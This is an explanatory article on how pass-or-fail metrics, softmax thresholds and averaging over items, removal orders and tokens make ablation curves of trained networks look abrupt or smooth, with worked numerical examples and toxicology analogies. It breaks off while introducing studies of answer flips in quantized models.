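# How the choice of metric affects the apparent abruptness of ablation damage in trained networks

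## What is an ablation curve, and what is its shape taken to show?

An ablation curve plots a trained neural network's performance on a task against the number or share of its parts that researchers have disabled. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, use the shape of the curve as evidence about how a network does the task. They often interpret a sudden drop as a sign that the whole task depends on one shared structure, and a slow decline as a sign that the network uses many separate rules, each handling a small part of the task. In both cases they treat the shape as a fact about the network, but it also depends on how they turn the network's outputs into a score.

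### From components to a prediction

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Most language models are transformers, which stack many layers with the same structure. Each layer has an attention block and a feedforward block (MLP). The attention block consists of several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The feedforward block consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in its input and adds a fixed vector to the block's output, scaled by the strength of its response. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can remove on its own, such as a layer, a head or a neuron.

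The components pass information to one another through the residual stream. For each position in the text, the network holds a vector, a long list of numbers, that starts as an encoding of the token there. Every head and feedforward block takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The stream is therefore a running sum, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) writes its state at any layer as the input encoding plus one term for each component so far.

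After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the logits, one raw number for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the logits are a sum over components too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with a separate term for every head, every feedforward block and the input.

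Suppose a miniature network has to complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" and has only three tokens to choose from. It has two heads and one feedforward block, and their contributions to the logits are these:

| Source | Rome | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input encoding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Head B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Feedforward block | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
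| **Logit (sum)** | **4.0** | **2.0** | **1.0** |

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The three powers here are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so Rome gets a probability of 0.84, Paris 0.11 and London 0.04. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct token's probability, here −ln 0.84, or 0.17. It would be zero if the network were certain of the correct token, and 0.69 if the network gave that token a probability of 0.5. On a longer text, the loss is the average over all tokens, and training adjusts the network's weights to make that average small.

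The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer, here 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0. The network's top choice is right whenever the margin is above zero. Head A adds 1.0 to the margin and head B adds 1.5, while the feedforward block subtracts 0.5 because it favours Paris over Rome. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes attention heads in real networks that also consistently lower performance on a task. Disabling such heads raises performance, so an ablation curve can rise before it falls.

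The table leaves out layer normalisation, a step in which real transformers rescale the residual stream before each block and usually once more before the final matrix. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so removing one component slightly changes the weight of all the others. The sum is exact only when analysts hold that factor constant, as they often do.

### Taking a component out

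Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that does not come from the normal computation on the current input. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, so the component adds nothing to the residual stream. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning as an activation (the value a component produces on a given input). Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, which a researcher can pick at random or choose carefully. For example, inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the rest of the sentence the same.

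The choice of replacement value affects how much damage the experimenter sees. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does harm. It deletes the component's information about the current input, and it may also disrupt later layers, either by making the input look like a different one or by producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training. They call this disruption spoofing. No type of ablation is reliably the mildest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in their image networks. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) ablated an internal broadcast signal in four models. On questions the models could answer from local information, zero and mean ablation changed the number of correct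 answers by between −14 and +17, whereas resampling reduced it by between 8 and 76.

### Drawing the curve

To get an ablation curve, a researcher ablates one component, measures performance, ablates a second while the first stays out, measures again, and so on. Morcos and colleagues did this with three image classifiers of increasing size, disabling growing shares of the units and plotting accuracy on the training images. By construction, each curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance, when all the units in question are gone, so the informative part is how accuracy falls in between. Morcos and colleagues also computed the area under the curve, which summarizes in one number how well a network withstands ablation, though two curves of quite different shape can have the same area.

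An ablation curve is defined partly by the order of removal, because each order gives the same network its own curve. Morcos and colleagues used ten random orders and reported the spread. Others rank the components first. *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) ranked the units of a layer by how active they were and ablated them once from each end of the ranking, which gave two accuracy curves for one network. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) combined ranked and random removal in a language model. For each number of heads, it set that many top-ranked attention heads to zero and compared the result with ablating the same number of random heads from outside the ranked sets. Its vertical axis was based on the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, and not on accuracy alone.

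Removing components in ranked order is a narrower test than removing them at random. If the ranking is good, the most important components go first and the curve falls early, regardless of the network's internal structure. The comparison with random heads is meant to separate the damage specific to the chosen heads from the damage that removing any equal number of heads would cause.

### Two hypotheses and their curves

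The shape of the curve is supposed to help decide between two accounts of how a network does a task. In one, the network is a heuristic ensemble, a collection of narrow rules that each cover some inputs and whose contributions add up to the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe arithmetic in language models this way in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Given "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties of the problem, such as the first number being even. No single neuron determines that the answer is 158, but each one relevant to the result raises the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest.

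Such a network should decline gradually for two reasons. First, the rules' contributions add together. If twenty rules each contribute 0.3 to a margin of 6.0, removing one leaves 5.7 and removing ten leaves 3.0, so each removal lowers the margin by the same amount. Second, the rules cover different inputs. A rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't affect a problem whose answer is 12, so removing that rule should harm performance on only some problems.

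Veit, Wilber and Belongie make a more general form of the argument in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). In a residual network, as in a transformer, each block adds its output to a running sum, so information can pass through any block or around it. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output, and deleting a block removes half of them. They deleted several blocks at random from an image classifier with 54 such blocks, and error rose smoothly with the number deleted. After ten deletions, about a thousandth of the paths remained, but the network still classified roughly four in five images correctly. They concluded that the paths do not depend strongly on one another and behave like an ensemble, whose performance changes smoothly as members are removed.

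In the other picture, all the computation for the task passes through a bottleneck, which is one component or a small set of them. Veit and colleagues also gave an example of this. They deleted one layer at a time from a trained 15-layer VGG network, an older design with no connections that bypass a layer. Deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance, because it broke the only path from input to output.

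Training can create a bottleneck of this kind in a transformer by putting an indispensable step in one place, even though the wiring provides a way around every component. Heimersheim and Nanda sketch a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single neuron raises the logit for "Prize" when it detects the combination. Corrupting the output of either the head or the neuron destroys the answer, because the neuron needs both words and nothing else in the network performs the neuron's function.

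As long as the removals hit only components outside the bottleneck, the margin stays near 6.0. Removing the bottleneck eliminates the whole margin for every input that relied on the shared step. The curve should therefore be flat, then drop steeply, then be flat again near chance. This steep drop is called a cliff, a stretch where most of the fall happens over a small part of the removals.

The shape of an averaged ablation curve depends on the order in which components are removed. Suppose that one of twenty components is a bottleneck and the other nineteen are irrelevant. In a random order, the bottleneck is equally likely to be removed at any step, so a quarter of the orders have lost it after five removals and half have lost it after ten. Each run has a cliff, but the average over many random orders is a straight line from intact performance down to chance. The bottleneck hypothesis therefore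 predicts a cliff in individual runs, or in an average over runs that all remove the bottleneck at the same step, but not in an average over random orders.

Both expectations are arguments about what happens inside the network. Veit and colleagues experimented on image classifiers and measured classification error, which counts each image as either right or wrong. Applying both predictions to language models or other metrics extends their reasoning and needs its own support.

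### From removal to plotted point

Several steps separate an ablation from the point plotted for it. The ablation changes the activations in the residual stream, which may change the outputs of later components that take the stream as input. The altered stream produces new logits. The experimenter then scores each test item with a metric, a rule that turns the network's outputs into a number, and averages the scores over items and often over orders of removal.

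The miniature network shows how much can happen along the way. Ablate head A with zeros, then head B, and assume for simplicity that the feedforward block's output stays the same:

| Ablated | Margin | Probability of Rome | Loss | Score for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Head A | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Heads A and B | −0.5 | 0.27 | 1.29 | 0 |

The margin falls by 1.0 and then by 1.5, exactly the amounts the two heads contributed. Components that behave like this are additive in logits. Judged by the last column alone, the same two removals make it look as if head A does nothing and head B does everything.

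A cliff in the curve can arise at any stage of this chain. The removal itself can cause one if the replacement value puts later layers in a state that never occurred in training. A cliff can also arise in the activations, when a component that depends on the ablated one fails along with it, which is the case the bottleneck hypothesis describes. The step from logits to probabilities can sharpen a fall because it is exponential. A pass-or-fail metric, which gives each item 1 or 0, can turn a steady loss of margin into a jump where the margin crosses zero. Averaging can smooth away a real collapse, as it does for the bottleneck under random removal orders. The plotted curve combines the effects of all these steps, so its shape alone does not identify which one produced the drop.

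## How does a pass-or-fail metric turn steady damage into a cliff?

A pass-or-fail metric can steepen an ablation curve in two ways. Exact match counts a multi-token answer as correct only if every token is right, so small losses in per-token accuracy multiply. And when a network always outputs its top choice, a correct token stays correct until its shrinking margin over the best alternative crosses zero. Both effects make accuracy drop faster than the damage grows, but multiplication alone can't produce the flat stretch before the fall that makes a curve look like a cliff.

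### Multiplying across tokens

Two common ways to choose each token from a language model's probabilities are sampling and greedy decoding. Sampling draws the token at random according to those probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit.

If a sampled answer has L tokens and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right (an exact match) is pᴸ. The loss on a token is −ln p, so p equals exp(−loss) and the exact-match rate equals exp(−L × loss). *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) derived this formula to explain why some skills seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and tested it on the GPT-3 family. The same formula applies to ablation, except that the loss rises as components are removed instead of falling as models grow.

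If the damage lowers p in equal steps, exact match behaves like this:

| Probability that a token is right | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0% |

When per-token accuracy p falls in equal steps, the first step lowers exact match the most. The slope of pᴸ is L × pᴸ⁻¹, which is greatest at p = 1, where a one-point drop in per-token accuracy lowers exact match by about L points. The curve therefore falls steeply at first and then flattens. The result is similar if the loss rises in equal steps, because each step multiplies exact match by the same factor. For example, if every removal adds 0.05 to the loss, each one reduces five-token exact match by 22% of its current value.

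The formula makes a fall steeper but doesn't create a plateau before it. Schaeffer and colleagues' curves do have a flat stretch, but it is among the small models, where pᴸ is close to zero. On an ablation curve, that stretch corresponds to the tail after the fall. If exact match stays near 100% over many removals and then drops, the probability of each token must have stayed near 1 for a while, and something other than the exponent must explain why.

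### A margin that crosses zero

Exact match falls more abruptly under greedy decoding than under sampling. In the miniature network, ablating head A and then head B lowered the probability of "Rome" from 0.84 to 0.63 and then to 0.27. If an answer had five tokens, each with these probabilities, exact match with sampling would be 42% for the intact network, 10% without head A and 0.1% without either head. With greedy decoding, it would be 100%, 100% and 0%. Both methods use the same logits, but greedy decoding always picks the correct token if its logit is the highest, no matter by how much.

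As a larger example, suppose that a network has 24 components that each add 0.5 to the margin of every test token, while the rest of the network favours the strongest wrong answer by 6.0 on average. Before any removal, the margins average 12.0 − 6.0 = 6.0. Some tokens are easier than others, so let the margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.0, which puts about two thirds of them between 5.0 and 7.0. The components are additive in logits, so each removal shifts the whole distribution down by 0.5 without changing its width.

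After n removals, the mean margin is 6.0 − 0.5n, and accuracy is the share of margins still above zero. The last column repeats the calculation with a spread of 4.0.

| Components removed | Mean margin | Single-token accuracy, spread 1 | Five-token exact match, spread 1 | Single-token accuracy, spread 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 8 | 2.0 | 98% | 89% | 69% |
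| 10 | 1.0 | 84% | 42% | 60% |
| 12 | 0.0 | 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 14 | −1.0 | 16% | 0% | 40% |
| 16 | −2.0 | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| 20 | −4.0 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 24 | −6.0 | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The mean margin falls by the same amount with each removal. With a spread of 1, accuracy loses only 2 points over the first eight removals, even though two thirds of the mean margin is gone by then, and it loses 82 points over the next six. All 24 components contribute equally and there is no bottleneck, so nothing special happens inside the network during those six removals.

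As with heads A and B, measuring only accuracy makes the last removal look responsible for the failure. A token with a margin of 5.8 in the intact network fails only at the twelfth removal, although each of the first eleven did just as much damage. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that when many components contribute and none is decisive, a discrete metric can make important components look irrelevant, or make one look like the only one that matters because it happened to push the output over the threshold.

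Multiple-choice accuracy isolates the threshold effect. It scores an item 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so each score depends on a single comparison rather than a product of probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore treat it as a step function, separately from exact match.

Greedy exact match combines the two effects. An answer is right only if its smallest margin is above zero. In the example, the smallest of five independent margins averages 4.84, with a spread of 0.67. That average is below 6.0, so exact match reaches 50% after about ten removals instead of twelve. The smallest margin also varies less, so the fall from 90% to 10% takes 3.4 removals instead of 5.1. For longer answers, exact match falls even earlier and more abruptly. With 100 tokens, it is down to 10% after eight removals, when 98% of individual tokens are still right.

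### Steepness measures how alike the test items are

In a normal distribution, 80% of the values lie within 1.28 spreads of the mean. Single-token accuracy therefore falls from 90% to 10% while the distribution moves by 2 × 1.28 spreads, which takes

2.56 × spread / step

removals, where the step is the margin lost per removal. With a spread of 1.0 and a step of 0.5, that is 5.1 removals. With a spread of 4.0 it is 20.5, most of the network's 24 components, and the curve is a gentle slope. If all the margins were identical, accuracy would drop from 100% to 0% as soon as the common margin crossed zero.

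The components and their effects are the same in all three cases, and only the test items differ. A test set built from a single template, such as three-digit subtraction, will probably have more uniform margins than a mixed benchmark, so the same network could show a cliff on the first and a slope on the second.

Making the removals smaller doesn't make the fall relatively wider either, because halving the step doubles the number of removals both before and during the fall. The width of the fall relative to its midpoint is 2.56 × spread / mean margin, which doesn't depend on the step size.

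Toxicologists have long faced the same statistical problem. When they give groups of animals increasing doses of a poison and plot the percentage that die, the curve is usually S-shaped. Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, explained this shape by supposing that each animal has its own lethal dose, the smallest that will kill it. A dose then kills every animal whose lethal dose is at or below it, so if lethal doses are normally distributed, the percentage killed follows the cumulative normal distribution. His method, probit analysis, converts each percentage into a number of standard deviations, which turns the S into a straight line.

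In an ablation experiment, a test item corresponds to the animal and the number of removals to the dose. An item's lethal dose is its margin in the intact network divided by the margin lost with each removal. Bliss interpreted the slope of the dose-response line as a measure of how closely individuals agree in their sensitivity to the poison, and researchers still use it that way. *Insecticide-impregnated dog collars for the control of visceral leishmaniasis*, a study of sandflies, takes a lower slope as a sign of a more mixed population.

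One of Bliss's examples used flour beetles exposed to carbon disulphide gas for five hours. In one series, mortality rose from 7% at 49 mg per litre to 94% at 69 mg per litre. It rose this steeply because the beetles tolerated similar doses, even though they shared no organ whose failure could kill them all at once. Similarly, a steep accuracy curve could come from thousands of test items that each depend on different components, provided that the items fail at about the same amount of damage.

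The comparison is inexact because the dose scales differ. Bliss found that mortality usually gave a straight line only when he plotted it against the logarithm of the dose, because equal percentage increases in dose had equal effects. The margin model assumes that each removal subtracts the same amount from the margin, so it uses the plain number of removals.

Newman and McCloskey (2000), in *The Individual Tolerance Concept Is Not the Sole Explanation*, pointed out that the same S-curve would arise if individuals had no fixed tolerance and death were random, equally likely for all of them at a given dose. They tested the two explanations by exposing the same fish more than once. Forty zebra fish were each given an anaesthetic five times, and each took a fairly consistent time to succumb, with about 28% of the remaining variation due to neither the individual, its size nor the trial. But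 mosquitofish that survived a salt exposure that killed 56% of their group were no hardier in a second lethal exposure than fish that had never faced one. If tolerance were fixed, nearly all of these survivors should have lived through the second exposure. The result was the same with another poison, pentachlorophenol, and Newman and McCloskey concluded that neither explanation is enough alone.

In a network, the decoding method largely determines whether each item has a fixed tolerance for damage or passes by chance. Under greedy decoding, the tolerance is fixed, and running an item again gives the same answer. Under sampling, an accuracy of 50% could mean that half the items are always right or that every item is right half the time. Unlike a toxicologist, a researcher can find out which by running each item many times at the same level of ablation.

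Greater variety among items flattens the curve but doesn't necessarily make it straight. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* disputes the claim that differences in individual sensitivity make a population's dose-response curve linear. In the margin model, accuracy falls in a straight line only if the intact margins are spread evenly over a range, for instance with equal numbers of items at every value from 0 to 12.

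The shape of an accuracy curve still depends partly on the mechanism. The example assumed that each component helps every item equally, but the rules in a heuristic ensemble are supposed to cover different inputs. Suppose each removal takes 1.0 from a random half of the items and nothing from the rest. The average loss is still 0.5, but some items lose more than others, so the spread grows from 1.0 to about 2.0 by the twelfth removal. The fall from 90% to 10% then takes about ten removals instead of five. Narrow rules therefore make the curve gentler, but so does a more varied test set, and the accuracy curve alone isn't enough to distinguish the two causes.

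### When token errors are correlated

The exact-match figures above assume that the tokens in an answer succeed or fail independently. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this is untrue, but keep the assumption because the results resemble the published curves. They also assume a constant error rate per token, an assumption they call empirically false.

When answers are sampled, token probabilities can be multiplied even if errors on different tokens aren't independent. The chance of producing the whole answer is the chance that the first token is right, times the chance that the second is right given the first, and so on. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) bases its reliability formula on similar conditional rates. Researchers normally compute the loss with the correct earlier tokens in the context, which gives exactly these conditional probabilities. For any single item, exp(−L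 × loss) is therefore the exact chance of producing the whole answer, as long as the software samples from the network's unmodified probabilities.

The formula can fail when the loss is averaged over items of different difficulty. Suppose half the items in a test of five-token answers have p = 1 for every token and the other half have p = 0.5. The average loss is 0.35, so the formula gives an exact match of 18%. The true figure is 52%, because the easy half is always right and the hard half is right 3% of the time. When errors cluster in certain items, exact match is higher than the average loss suggests.

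Correlation between token margins also affects exact match for greedy answers. After twelve removals in the example, half of all tokens are wrong. Five-token exact match is then 3% if margins within an answer are independent and 17% if their correlation is 0.5. If all five tokens of an answer always have the same margin, they fail together, and exact match is 50%, the same as single-token accuracy. Positive correlation therefore reduces the extra steepening from answer length but does not change the threshold effect.

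Evidence from intact models suggests that token errors are poorly described as independent. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three reasoning models on tasks of varying length, such as addition and list reversal, using about 200,000 prompts. A constant, independent error rate per token did not fit the results well. They proposed instead that small errors accumulate inside the network and that a token goes wrong once the accumulated error passes a threshold. An answer is then right only if its largest accumulated error stays below the threshold, which corresponds to its smallest margin staying above zero.

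The threshold formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which errors can occur. With two directions, accuracy at length c is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If r is set so that accuracy is 63% at length 100, the formula gives 98% at length 50 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate that also gives 63% at length 100 gives 80% and 40% at those lengths. Accuracy under the threshold formula therefore stays nearly flat at first and then falls more sharply, even though no component has been removed.

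This is good evidence that thresholds shape accuracy curves in practice, though the damage in these experiments came from longer tasks, not ablation. The formula failed completely on one task and deviated systematically on some others. A version in which uncorrelated errors accumulate fitted about as well as the one Raju and Netrapalli preferred, so the fits don't show how strongly the errors are correlated.

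The exponent L may also be too large. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue from earlier studies, without fitting any curves, that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that these key tokens carry most of the risk. If only two tokens of a five-token answer are hard, each is right 84% of the time, and the other three are always right, exact match is about 71%, compared with 42% if all five were equally hard. But concentrating the errors is not enough to soften the decline. A hundred tokens with an error rate of 1% give an exact match of 37%, and packing the same expected number of errors into nine tokens gives 35%. The gentler decline that they predict for long answers depends on their hypothesis that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer.

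### The elbow in the loss

Loss is a continuous metric, so it doesn't jump when a margin crosses zero. It does bend there. In a choice between two tokens, softmax gives the correct one a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−margin)), and the loss is

ln(1 + exp(−margin)).

For a token that starts with a margin of 6.0 and loses 0.5 per removal, the loss develops as follows:

| Components removed | Margin | Loss |
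|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.69 |
| 16 | −2.0 | 2.13 |
| 20 | −4.0 | 4.02 |
| 24 | −6.0 | 6.00 |

The first eight removals add 0.12 to the loss and the last eight add 3.9, although every removal lowers the margin by the same amount. The rate at which loss rises as the margin falls equals the probability of the wrong answer. That probability is 0.25% at a margin of 6.0, 50% at zero and almost 100% at −6.0, so the loss curve is nearly flat at first and rises by almost 0.5 per removal at the end. The curve has an elbow rather than a cliff, because loss keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off near zero. But a reader who saw only the first sixteen removals could mistake the elbow for the point where something in the network broke.

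The bend also explains how sampled accuracy can have a plateau. The power-of-L formula doesn't produce one by itself, but while the margin is large, the loss hardly changes and p stays close to 1. If every item had the same margin, sampled accuracy on a two-way choice would fall from 90% to 10% over 8.8 removals, as the margin went from 2.2 to −2.2. Greedy accuracy would fall from 100% to 0% as the margin crossed zero.

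With more than two tokens to choose from, the loss curve can bend well before the model makes its first mistake. Suppose 99 wrong tokens all have logits 2.0 below the correct one. Greedy decoding still picks the correct token, but its probability is only 7% and its loss is 2.67. The loss curve for such a token bends at a margin of about 4.6, where the wrong tokens together become as probable as the correct one.

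Heimersheim and Nanda show these differences in a real network. They patched activations into GPT-2 Medium at successive layers as it completed "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", and plotted several metrics for the same experiment. The rank of the correct answer jumped near layer 15 but didn't reflect any of the other changes. Near layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produced a jump in probability. After that layer, the log-probability (the negative of the loss) barely rose. They also note that a component that adds 2 to the answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

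## How does an average hide a collapse?

An average hides a collapse when individual failures are abrupt but happen at different points. If twenty items each fail in one step, but at twenty different removals, their average declines smoothly. Averaging over random removal orders has the same effect. An average over the tokens of ordinary text may also barely change while the network completely loses an ability. Switching to a continuous metric does not fix these problems, because averaging removes the information.

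### Averaging over items

Suppose a network has 20 components and a test has 100 items. Each item depends on only one component, and each component supports five items. An item has a margin of 6.0 while its component is in place and −3.0 after that component is removed. Each removal makes five more items fail and doesn't affect the rest, so after k removals accuracy is 100 − 5k percent and the mean margin is 6.0 − 0.45k.

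Now take a second network in which each of the 20 components adds 0.45 to the margin of every item. Its mean margin follows exactly the same line:

| Components removed | Mean margin, both networks | Accuracy, one component per item | Accuracy, all components shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 3.75 | 75% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.50 | 50% | 100% |
| 13 | 0.15 | 35% | 100% |
| 14 | −0.30 | 30% | 0% |
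| 20 | −3.00 | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy falls gradually in the first network even though every item collapses in a single step, and it drops abruptly in the second even though every item declines steadily. The gradual curve describes the first network as a whole reasonably well, since no component serves all the items, but it describes any single answer badly, because each answer has its own bottleneck.

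Each item in the first network has only two states, so any metric that scores items separately and then averages them, including loss, gives a straight line. The two networks differ in how the margins are distributed across items. After ten removals, half the items in the first network have a margin of 6.0 and half have a margin of −3.0, while every item in the second has a margin of 1.5.

The line is straight only because each component serves the same number of items. If the number served is instead proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/20, the most-used component serves 28% of the items and the top five serve 63%. Removing the most-used components first lowers accuracy to 37% after five removals. Removing the least-used first leaves accuracy at 63% after fifteen removals, and the last five bring it to zero, a drop that looks much like a cliff.

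Psychologists had this problem with learning curves. William Estes warned in 1956 that the shape of a group's average curve does not determine the shape of the individual curves behind it. If every animal masters a task in one jump, but on different trials, the average curve rises gradually. Keith Hayes had proposed the backward curve in 1953, which counts trials back from the point where each animal reached a set standard. This lines up the jumps before they are averaged.

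A similar idea may explain why the loss of language models falls so smoothly as they grow. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge consists of many discrete skills, called quanta, each either learned or not. If the k-th most common skill matters for a share of samples proportional to k^−(α+1), and the network learns the common ones first, then the excess loss after n skills is the sum over the skills still missing. That sum is roughly proportional to n^−α, so the loss curve looks smooth even though each new skill lowers it in a discrete step.

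They built a task with this structure. The network received a string of 100 bits and had to output whether the number of ones among three of them was odd or even. Extra bits indicated which of 500 subtasks applied, each with its own three bits, and some subtasks were much more common than others. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured the effect in a similar experiment with 64 tasks, where the average took 22.6 times as long to make its transition as the median single task. They also combined pairs of skills into composite tasks. The loss on one such task fell halfway when the network learned the first skill, levelled off, and fell again when it learned the second, so even the curve for a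 single task can have several steps.

The evidence is weaker for real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured loss token by token in the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens draw on many skills, and concede that a process with no underlying jumps might be the simpler explanation. They had only one training run per size, so some of the apparent jumps could be noise. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training, and found breakthroughs in arithmetic and English that were not visible in the overall loss.

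*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the all-or-nothing premise to derive a scaling law for models trained repeatedly on a limited corpus.

Another successor, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), keeps the premise but finds that the original model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. Since different assumptions about skills all produce smooth curves, a smooth curve is not evidence for or against discrete skills. These studies also examine learning rather than ablation, and a skill that a network acquires in one jump need not disappear in one jump when researchers ablate components.

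### Averaging over removal orders

With one bottleneck among 20 components, the average over random orders is the straight line described earlier, 1 − k/20 after k removals. With more than one critical component, the average bends. The table gives the share of runs in which the task still works, first for one bottleneck, then for a task that needs all of three components, and last for a task that any one of three components can do alone:

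| Components removed | One bottleneck | All of three needed | Any of three enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 75% | 40% | 99% |
| 10 | 50% | 11% | 89% |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 60% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every run behind these three columns goes from fully working to fully broken in a single removal. The shape of the average curve depends on how many components the task needs and whether they can replace one another. The middle column falls steeply and then levels off, like exact match on a long answer, so a reader who sees only the average could easily confuse the two.

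Error bars can make the collapse even harder to see. After ten removals in the one-bottleneck case, every run is at 100% or 0%, and the average is 50%. The standard deviation between runs is 50 points, which should make readers suspicious. But the standard error of the mean is 16 points with ten removal orders and 1.6 points with a thousand, so a plot that shows only the standard error looks more like a well-measured gradual decline as orders are added.

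Averaging over training runs has the same effect. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each of several sizes. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The chance of succeeding rose smoothly with size, although individual runs did not end up halfway between the two groups.

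### Averaging over tokens

Researchers who compress language models often judge the damage by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss on ordinary text. Most of that text has little to do with any one ability. Michaud and colleagues found that losses near zero were by far the most common in the Pythia models, but that tokens with these losses contributed little to the mean. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7, many of which are presumably hard for any model to predict.

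Suppose that one token in 200 requires a certain ability, such as recalling a fact, and that ablation destroys this ability. The loss on these tokens rises from 0.1 to 5.0, so the probability of the right token falls from 90% to under 1%. The average loss over the whole text rises by only 4.9/200, or about 0.025. If the average loss was 2.0 before, perplexity rises by 2.5%, from 7.39 to 7.57. Slight damage spread over all the tokens would produce the same increase and leave every ability more or less working.

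Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, found a gap of this kind in Vicuna, a family of open chatbot models. They pruned the models by setting a share of the individual weights (the sparsity) to zero, a finer intervention than ablating whole components. Perplexity did not change significantly up to 45–60% sparsity. On FreebaseQA, a set of factual questions, several pruning methods stayed within 5% of the intact model's performance at 20–25% sparsity, but none did at 30–35%, and performance collapsed as pruning continued.

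When Jaiswal and colleagues put documents containing the answer into the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed within the 5% tolerance up to about 40% sparsity and the 13-billion-parameter model up to about 50%. The ability to find a fact in a text evidently survives more pruning than the ability to recall it from the weights, and a single perplexity figure covers both abilities.

Pruning in a regular pattern, where only N of every M consecutive weights may be non-zero, harmed factual recall even more. Jaiswal and colleagues report drops of 50% or more. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) summarizes their benchmark and reports that models lost over 97% of their accuracy on FreebaseQA while perplexity remained reasonable.

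These comparisons change both the metric and the test data, because perplexity is a continuous metric on general text while question answering is a pass-or-fail metric on a special set of items. Some of the abruptness may come from the threshold effect. Jaiswal and colleagues saw a gentler decline on multiple-choice questions, which they attributed to the model having to select an answer instead of generating it exactly. Measuring loss on the answer tokens alone would separate the two effects. The same problem affects experiments that remove whole layers, where loss on text can change smoothly while question-answering performance drops sharply.

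### Changed answers under stable accuracy

Accuracy can also stay level because gains on some items offset losses on others. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied this in quantized models, whose weights (and sometimes activations) are stored with fewer bits. They compared the usual 16-bit Llama 2 and Yi chat models with six quantized versions on a range of benchmarks and counted flips, which are answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

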